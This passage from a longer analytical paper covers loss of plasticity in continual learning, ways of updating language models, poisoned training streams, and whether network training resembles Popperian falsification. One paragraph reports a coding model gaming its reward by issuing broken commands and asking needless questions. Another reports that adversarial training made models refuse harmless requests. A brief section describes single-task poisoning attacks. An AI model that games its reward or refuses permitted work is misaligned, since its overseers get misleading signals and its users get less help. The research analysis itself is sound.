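A network can lose its ability to learn new things, called plasticity, even when nobody tries to protect its old knowledge. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network on a long sequence of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 images per task and was tested on 200 others. Because each test covered only the current pair, forgetting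 earlier pairs did not lower the network's score.

On the early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear model or worse. Performance rose at first and then fell with many choices of architecture, step size and training algorithm.

Another experiment compared continued training with starting over. The network began with five classes of images and received five more at a time until it had 100. It always trained on all the classes so far, which ruled out forgetting as an explanation. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes the network did worse than one trained from scratch on the same data, despite the full replay. By the end its accuracy was 5% lower, about the same drop that removing a major advance in network design would cause.

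The closest test to online learning in the strict sense used handwritten digits. Dohare and colleagues scrambled the pixels of 60,000 images in a fixed way, showed the network each image once, and then switched to a new scrambling, up to 800 times. Accuracy again rose and then declined steadily. Three changes inside the network accompanied the decline:

- Up to a quarter of the units died, meaning that they output zero for every input. A dead unit has a gradient of zero, so training can't revive it directly.
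- The average size of the weights kept growing, which tends to slow gradient descent.
- The remaining units became more alike, so the network had fewer distinct features to build on.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, restores some of the randomness that a network has at the start of training. At each step, it scores every unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average of this score. From time to time it replaces the least useful unit with a new one that has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's predictions, and the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn. Replacing about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512 was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in both image experiments. Keeping the weights small and adding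 a little noise to them also helped, but several standard techniques, including the Adam optimizer, made the problem worse.

These networks were small by current standards, and the tasks changed abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that blending each task gradually into the next greatly reduces the loss of plasticity. They argue that after a small change the old weights still lie close to a good solution, and gradient descent can follow that solution as it moves. But Dohare and colleagues also found a decline on a slowly changing problem, although their network had only five hidden units.

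Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each cycle they measured how fast a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. Every model eventually learned it more slowly, but this loss of plasticity began later in larger models. Their fitted formula predicts that doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, and that a model with a billion weights would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it.

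Three of the models showed the same decline when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so the decline can occur even when the source stays steady. Dead units, large weights and poorly functioning attention layers appeared in some models but not others, and none fully explained the decline. Resetting the network isn't a good solution for language models, because it also erases what they know. *FIRE* (2026) found that a full reset before further pretraining lost more than it gained, while a partial reset improved the balance between loss and gain.

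### Language models: new weights or outside memory

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release. The model can still use new information if software stores notes or documents and puts the relevant ones into its input. Developers can instead keep training the weights.

Updating a neural network's weights can quickly damage what it already knows. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 new facts, one after another, and then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on these questions fell by 89% after ordinary training, by 71% when they trained only a small add-on, and by 11% with their own method, which taught the model at least as many of the new facts. Their method gives the model a table of a million memory slots, and each word activates only a few of them. For each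 new fact, training changes only the 500 slots that the fact activates much more than ordinary text does.

Learning a document just by training on it while reading is harder. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested whether such updates could replace text that no longer fits into the model's input. The updates recovered none of the accuracy lost without that text.

Another approach is self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) show a model examples of a new skill, then train the same model to respond without the examples as it did with them. The model forgets much less than it does in ordinary training on the examples.

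Which method works best depends on how the world changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one model with 8 billion weights. When three unrelated subjects were taught in turn, only a version of self-distillation finished at or above its starting level on all three. A method that rewrites the model's instructions gained almost 40% on financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain when the subject changed to biology. Self-distillation did badly when the task was to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia, and its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning did best on changed facts but did badly at predicting share prices, where the feedback was mostly noise.

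*Position* (2026) points out that notes kept as memory outside the weights either grow without limit or lose details through compression. Such memory can still be very useful when the same problems recur. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that builds these memory systems, turned feedback from each task into written rules that a frozen model could look up. The model's success rate rose as the rules accumulated, while the same model without them did not improve.

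Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Continual-ARC*. Their stream has 200 puzzles based on 25 rules for transforming a grid of coloured squares, and each rule returns several times with a new grid. Every wrong answer and every worked example adds to the learner's penalty. After the stream, they froze the learner and measured how much lower its penalty was than that of a copy that had kept nothing. The table shows results for a model with 9 billion weights.

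| What the model kept | Saving on rules from the stream | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 37% | −1% |
| One tested program per rule | 65% | 3% |
| Updated weights | 57% | 29% |

The stored programs did best on familiar rules, but only the updated weights helped with new ones. The weights learned by imitating a stronger model, so some of the gain came from having a good teacher. But when the same teacher instead wrote notes for the smaller model, they saved at most 34% on familiar rules and little or nothing on new ones. The results on new rules matter more for the proposal to train on problematic data, because its purpose is to produce a better rule rather than a list of past corrections.

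Some companies already update model weights from live use. According to a summary on daily.dev, the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions and releases a new version every five hours. Users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they could add up over many releases if the model doesn't lose earlier ones.

### A stream made only of failures

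A critic who sends only failures creates a drifting stream even if the source is steady, because the failures change whenever the network does. The gradient on such a stream no longer estimates the gradient on ordinary data. Training on the stream fits the network to the examples it currently gets wrong, which can worsen its performance on examples it already handles well.

A thorough critic would correct some of the damage. In the invoice example, training on B makes the filter misclassify A, so A becomes a counterexample again. If the critic returns A and then B again, the filter ends up classifying both correctly. This is why CycleRobust goes back through its training set until it finds no errors. A critic who looks only for new kinds of failure would miss the renewed error on A.

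Replaying ordinary data gives more reliable protection. Suppose a share $r$ of the training examples are failures and the rest are a fair sample of ordinary data. Then

$$\text{error on ordinary data} \le \frac{\text{error on the mixture}}{1-r}.$$

If failures make up half of a mixture with ordinary data, and the rule errs on 2% of the mixture, it errs on at most 4% of the ordinary data. If failures make up one sixth, as in Nie and colleagues' mixture of standard and adversarial data, the maximum is 2.4%. With failures alone, the rule's error rate sets no limit on how often it errs on ordinary data. The ordinary data have to come from outside the critic's stream.

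A model that learns while in use can also affect which of its failures are recorded. Cursor's model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both behaviours reduced its recorded failures but made it less useful. Cursor noticed them through monitoring and changed the reward.

### Poisoned streams

An open stream also lets outsiders insert harmful examples. Most defences against this poisoning look for outliers and assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad. In continual learning, an attacker can concentrate the bad data in one stretch. If one task in a hundred is poisoned, only 1% of the stream is bad, but the network may see nothing else for a while. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) presents an attack that requires access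 to just one task's data and no access to the trained model. As its title indicates, the damage is severe in systems that keep no old examples to replay.

Selecting for failures makes poisoning easier because it concentrates an attacker's examples, just as it concentrates labelling mistakes. If a filter errs on 1% of messages and an attacker supplies labels that contradict its predictions for another 0.1% of the stream, the attacker's examples make up about 9% of the data that an error-seeking learner trains on. Rechecking the labels would catch crude attacks.

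*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that a learner can converge despite poisoned data if a defence verifies data from task to task and the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total. An attacker who poisoned 100 of the first 10,000 tasks and 1,000 of the first million would meet this condition, but one who kept poisoning 1% of all tasks would not.

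## Whether this is falsification in Popper's sense

Buchholz and Raidl based their proposal on an analogy between network training and falsification. If the analogy is weak, so is the philosophical case for the proposal, although the proposal could still work for other reasons.

### The four parallels

The comparison is with Lakatos's version of falsification, which answers several objections to Popper's. Observations depend on instruments, so an astronomer who sees something surprising can blame the telescope instead of the theory. Scientists can also rescue a theory by adjusting its auxiliary assumptions. Lakatos therefore treated falsification as a decision to reject a theory, which is weaker than proving it false. Scientists agree to trust certain instruments and theories as background knowledge, and they reject a theory once they have another that fits the evidence and has more empirical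 content. In Lakatos's words, "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory."

| Parallel | Science | Network training |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Scientists leave their instruments and the theory behind them unquestioned | The developer fixes the architecture, and only the weights change |
| Rejection | A better theory replaces the old one | Weights with a lower average loss replace the old ones |
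| Reproducible effect | One odd observation is not enough | The loss averages over all the training examples |
| Simplicity | Scientists prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits | Gradient descent tends toward small weights |

The parallel about background knowledge is true but shows little, since almost any procedure holds something fixed. Buchholz and Raidl grant that an architecture and a telescope are different kinds of thing, and claim only that convention and practical experience determine both. The labels seem a closer match for the telescope, because training treats them as correct and a faulty label, like a faulty lens, can make a good rule look bad. The architecture is perhaps closer to what Lakatos called the hard core of a research programme, the part that scientists shield from refutation.

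### Replacing a rule without testing it

Let $R_n(h)$ be the average loss of a rule $h$ on the $n$ training examples, and let $h_k$ be the rule after $k$ steps of training. Buchholz and Raidl give an exact criterion for rejection:

$$h_k \text{ is falsified if and only if } R_n(h_{k+1}) < R_n(h_k).$$

Stochastic gradient descent never makes this comparison. It moves the weights using one example or a small batch, and keeps the new rule whether the average loss fell or rose. Suppose the rule is a single number $w$, nine of the ten training examples have the value 0, the tenth has the value 10, and the loss is the squared difference. The best choice is $w = 1$, with an average loss of 9. If the learner is at $w = 1$ and draws the tenth example, the gradient is $-18$, and a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to 2.8, which raises the average loss to 12.24. The algorithm has discarded the best available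 rule, although nothing falsified it by the criterion.

Buchholz and Raidl could reply that only the trend matters, because small steps lead downhill on average. This is fair far from the minimum, but at the minimum any move raises the loss. A better reply is that developers can store the best version so far and return it at the end. The paper describes gradient descent roughly this way, as an algorithm that outputs the weights with the lowest average loss. The stored version is then a benchmark, which a later version replaces only if its loss is lower. But then any rejection comes from the comparison with the benchmark, and gradient descent only produces the versions to be compared.

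Even a learner that followed the criterion exactly would fall short of falsification in Popper's sense. Under the criterion, a network that misclassifies half its training examples still counts as unfalsified if it finds no better set of weights nearby. Lakatos could accept this, since he thought a theory should be rejected only when there is a better alternative. But scientists compare a theory with whatever rivals anyone has thought of, whereas each training step considers a single rival that is almost identical to the current rule.

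### Averages and repeatable failures

Buchholz and Raidl think the average loss makes Popper's demand for a reproducible effect precise, because a few erroneous examples barely affect it.

Averaging also weakens genuine refutations. Suppose rule A errs on 30 of 1,000 training messages and rule B errs on 20 different ones. Under a loss that counts errors, B replaces A, although 20 messages that A classified correctly refute B. The criterion makes no allowance for chance either, so a fall from 30 errors to 29 counts as falsification even though a new sample could easily reverse the result.

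Average loss also doesn't show whether errors follow a pattern or are scattered noise. Twenty errors might be 20 unrelated labelling mistakes or 20 spam messages that used the same disguise, and the average loss could be the same either way. Only the filter's failure on disguised spam is a reproducible effect in Popper's sense, since anyone can write another such message and see the filter miss it.

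Buchholz and Raidl partly anticipate this. They accept that training maximizes average accuracy and doesn't aim to eliminate strictly false hypotheses, and they think Lakatos's version of falsificationism shares this more modest goal. This preserves the parallel but weakens the proposal somewhat, because if average accuracy is all that matters, a rare failure deserves attention only in proportion to how often it occurs, and there is little reason to look for it.

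### Simplicity of a rule and simplicity of a class

Popper preferred simple hypotheses because they are easier to refute. In his example, the claim that a law of nature is linear is simpler than the claim that it is parabolic. Three observations can refute the linear claim, while any three with different inputs fit some parabola or straight line.

Each of these hypotheses covers a whole class of functions. A trained network is a single function that predicts a label for every input, so one counterexample refutes it, whether its weights are large or small. Popper preferred simpler hypotheses because they are easier to refute, and that reason doesn't apply to small weights. Buchholz and Raidl criticize earlier comparisons for using the VC dimension, which measures a class, when Popper's simplicity belongs to a single hypothesis. But Popper's own example seems to support the earlier comparisons.

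Learning theory does not fill the gap either. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that the theory justifies a preference for simplicity, but only among hypothesis classes. A learner needs fewer examples to get close to the best rule in a simpler class. But if the class contains no good rule, getting close to its best one is worth little, so the designer's prior knowledge of the problem limits how simple the class should be.

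Popper's scientist first rejects a hypothesis and then picks the simplest replacement. Buchholz and Raidl exclude training methods that explicitly penalize complexity because these merge the two steps. The same objection applies to gradient descent, because each update both moves away from the old rule and chooses the new one.

They could give up Popper's reason and keep only the observed bias toward simple rules, which they treat as uncontroversial. But they concede that researchers disagree about which kind of simplicity gradient descent is biased toward.

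### Elimination and weighting in online learning

The halving algorithm in online learning resembles falsification in Popper's sense. It permanently discards every rule that gets an example wrong, much as one white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black. This depends on reliable labels and on the assumption that some rule in the class is always right. Popper would not grant the second assumption in advance. If it is false, the examples may eventually eliminate every rule in the class. The learner would then have no rule left but would have learned that the theory behind the class was wrong, which Popper would value.

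When no rule is perfect, refutation in this sense is useless because it would eliminate every rule. The learner can only ask how often each rule errs, and no finite sample contradicts a claimed error rate. Suppose someone claims that a filter errs on at most 5% of messages, and it then fails on five random messages in a row. If the claim is true, the chance of this is at most about 3 in 10 million, but it isn't zero. Scientists who reject the claim are making the kind of methodological decision that Lakatos described.

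Hedge, which lowers a rule's weight after each error, comes close to Lakatos's dictum. If every rule errs in the same round, all the weights shrink by the same factor and each rule's share stays the same. An error lowers a rule's share only if some rival avoided it. Rejection is also never final. With the earlier step size of about 0.06, a rule that has made 100 more errors than its rival has about 0.25% of the rival's weight. If the rival then makes 100 more errors than the rule, their weights are equal again.

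### Three dimensions of refutability

Before Buchholz and Raidl, philosophers and computer scientists mostly compared Popper with learning theory through numbers that describe a class of hypotheses. Popper defined the dimension of a theory as the number $d$ such that no $d$ observations can refute it but some $d+1$ observations can. Corfield and colleagues noticed that this sounds much like the VC dimension but differs from it.

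The theory that a straight line separates two kinds of points in a plane has Popper dimension 2, because it is compatible with any two points, whatever their labels, but three points on a line with the labels $+$, $-$, $+$ refute it. Its VC dimension is 3, because a line can separate three points in every possible way if they form a triangle, but no four points allow this. For example, no line separates the corners of a square if opposite corners share a label and neighbouring corners differ.

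The Popper dimension is one less than the size of the smallest set that the class cannot label in every way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that it can label in every way. The Littlestone dimension is the number of errors an opponent can force by choosing inputs one at a time. It is infinite for straight lines, because the opponent can place every point on one line and use the binary search that forces any learner of cutoffs to keep making errors.

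| Theory | Popper | VC | Littlestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cutoff separates points on a line | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Some straight line separates points in a plane | 2 | 3 | infinite |
| Some flat plane separates points in space | 2 | 4 | infinite |
| Exactly one of 1,000 senders is a spammer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For classes like these, the numbers never decrease from left to right. A low Popper dimension means a few well-placed observations could refute the theory. A low VC dimension means a modest random sample is enough to choose a good rule. A finite Littlestone dimension guarantees that proposing and refuting rules can end after a fixed number of refutations, provided the learner may propose any rule.

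Corfield and colleagues consider whether Popper made a mistake. He gave the theory that all planets move in ellipses a dimension of 5. But no ellipse passes through three points on a straight line, so strictly the dimension is 2. If astronomers can't measure positions exactly, they can never be sure that three points are on a line, and the dimension becomes 3, because some arrangements of four points still don't fit any ellipse, even roughly.

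Popper also regarded sine waves as simple. The family $\sin(bx)$ has only one adjustable number, $b$, but Corfield and colleagues point out that its VC dimension is infinite if the sign of the wave gives the label. They go slightly too far when they write that the family can label any finite set of distinct points in every way. No wave in the family is positive at 1, 2 and 4 and negative at 3. If a wave is positive at 1 and 2, $b$ must be between 0 and 90 degrees, ignoring full turns. If it is also negative at 3, $b$ must be more than 60 degrees, and the wave is then negative at 4. Four well-chosen observations can therefore refute the theory, so Popper's opinion of sine waves fits his own definition better than it first appears.

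### Counting what a theory rules out

Balduzzi (2011), in *Falsification and future performance*, connects the two fields without Popper's dimension. Before anyone sees the labels of $n$ inputs, there are $2^n$ ways to label them, and a class can fit only some of these perfectly. Balduzzi treats the rest as hypotheses that the class falsifies, and counts them in bits:

$$F = n - \log_2(\text{number of labellings that the class can fit}).$$

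For cutoffs and 10,000 messages with different scores, the class can fit 10,001 labellings, so $F$ is about 9,987 out of a possible 10,000. With probability $1-\delta$, the error rate on new data of any rule in the class is at most

$$\text{training error} + 2.04\sqrt{1 - \frac{F}{n}} + 0.83\sqrt{\frac{1 + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the terms after the training error add up to about 9 percentage points. For a network that can match any labelling, $F = 0$ and the bound exceeds 200%. By Balduzzi's count, this network falsifies nothing, even if every step of its training satisfies Buchholz and Raidl's criterion. Balduzzi measures falsification by counting the possible data that a theory excludes, while Buchholz and Raidl count the rules that the data displace.

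Balduzzi's formula also supplies a reason to trust a theory's next prediction, which Popper did not. He held only that surviving severe tests corroborates a theory. Corfield and colleagues find this odd, since people rely on astronomers' forecasts of eclipses, and they suggest that a bound on future error might have filled the gap to his satisfaction. The gap matters for training on problematic data, where the aim is a final rule that people can rely on. Even if a rule survived every test that a Popperian critic devised, Popper's account would give no assurance about the next input.

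### Falsification as an active search

Corfield and colleagues also offer a more charitable reading, in which Popper was interested in what machine learning researchers now call active learning. This helps explain another disagreement between Popper's view and VC dimension. Popper thought a theory about all heavenly bodies was easier to refute than the same theory about planets alone, because a tester has more places to look. But extending a class of rules to more inputs can raise its VC dimension and never lowers it, and a higher VC dimension makes the class harder to refute by that measure. More inputs help someone who is searching for a refutation, but they also give the class more chances to fit whatever data happen to arrive.

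Their example of body measurements shows that a search can refute a theory with fewer people. A man whose measurements lie on a straight line between those of two women refutes the theory that a plane separates the sexes. In a random sample with exact measurements, three people would practically never line up like this, so a passive learner would have to rely on larger groups. However, a small measurement error can undo the searcher's refutation. If the man's waist is really 91 cm instead of 90, he is off the line, and some plane separates him from both women. A refutation that survives small errors needs at least five people, such as four women whose measurements form the corners of a pyramid and a man well inside it. This agrees with Corfield and colleagues' observation that the Popper and VC dimensions of such theories coincide when nobody can measure exactly.

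Seldin and Schölkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, likewise contrast falsification, which is active, with supervised learning, in which the learner receives examples passively. They find concepts closer to Popper's, "although still distant", in learning with membership queries, in which the learner can choose any input and a teacher labels it.

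One of these concepts is the exclusion dimension, which Angluin (2001) lists in *Queries Revisited* among the measures of how many queries a class requires. For any labelling that matches no rule in the class, there is a smallest set of inputs whose labels fit at most one rule in the class. The size of this set measures how quickly a well-informed tester could rule out every rule except possibly one. The exclusion dimension is the largest such size over all these labellings.

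The theory that exactly one of 1,000 senders is a spammer illustrates the difference from Popper's measure. If two senders are spammers, observing those two refutes the theory, which is why its Popper dimension is 1. If nobody is a spammer, even the best tester has to clear 999 senders before only one candidate remains, so the exclusion dimension is 999. Popper's measure is based on the easiest refutation, while the exclusion dimension is based on the hardest case, in which the theory is false but nearly every observation agrees with it.

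*Bounds in Query Learning* uses a similar quantity, the consistency dimension $c$, to bound the number of proposals a learner needs if it can propose only certain rules. If the Littlestone dimension is $d$ and $c$ is greater than 1, $c^d$ proposals are enough. For the spammer, $c$ is 1,000 and $d$ is 1, so the bound is 1,000 proposals.

### What counts as seeking disconfirmation

Someone who wants to refute a rule still has to decide which cases to examine. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed "increasing by 2" and tested triples such as 6, 8, 10. The true rule was "increasing numbers", so every triple that fit their guess also fit the rule and could not reveal the mistake. They needed to test a triple that their guess excluded, such as 2, 4, 7.

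Psychologists took this as evidence of a harmful bias toward confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that the criticism confuses testing cases that the hypothesis predicts will lack the property in question with testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Popper recommended the second. In Wason's task the two coincide only because the true rule is broader than the guess. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", only triples that fit the guess, such as 1, 3, 5, could have refuted it.

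Suppose 5% of mail is spam, a filter marks 5% of mail as spam, and 4% of mail is in both groups. The filter then wrongly blocks 1% of mail and misses spam that makes up another 1%. The chance of finding an error depends on which messages a tester examines.

| Messages examined | Chance that one refutes the filter | Type of error found |
|---|---|---|
| Any message | 2% | Both |
| Marked as spam | 20% | Wrongly blocked |
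| Let through | About 1% | Missed spam |
| Known to be spam | 20% | Missed spam |
| Known to be harmless | About 1% | Wrongly blocked |

A tester who "looks for confirmation" by checking marked messages finds errors 19 times as often as one who checks messages the filter let through. When the hypothesis covers the same share $p$ of cases as the target, this ratio is $(1-p)/p$. Klayman and Ha conclude that testing expected positives is a sensible habit when the property is rare and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases. They think such cases are common, and give schizophrenia and stars with planets as examples.

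Checking only the cases a rule marks positive fails if the tester cares about the cases it misses. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people can check the candidates judged competent, but a doctor who fears missing a dangerous infection has to test people judged healthy, even though most of those tests find nothing. If a spam filter marked only 4% of mail and all of it was spam, checking the marked messages would never reveal an error, however much spam the filter missed.

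Adversarial data collection can be one-sided in the same way. Dinan and colleagues' writers tried only to get offensive messages past the filter, so they found offensive messages it missed but no harmless ones it blocked. Hu and colleagues' adversarial training also concentrated on harmful requests, and it made language models refuse more harmless ones.

In a 1980 variant of Wason's task, Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants that every triple was either "DAX" or "MED". Increasing numbers were DAX and everything else was MED. Participants did much better than in the original task, although they tested even fewer triples that they expected not to fit their hypothesis. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each. A developer could try the same remedy by asking some critics to write spam that gets through and others to write harmless messages that the filter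 blocks.
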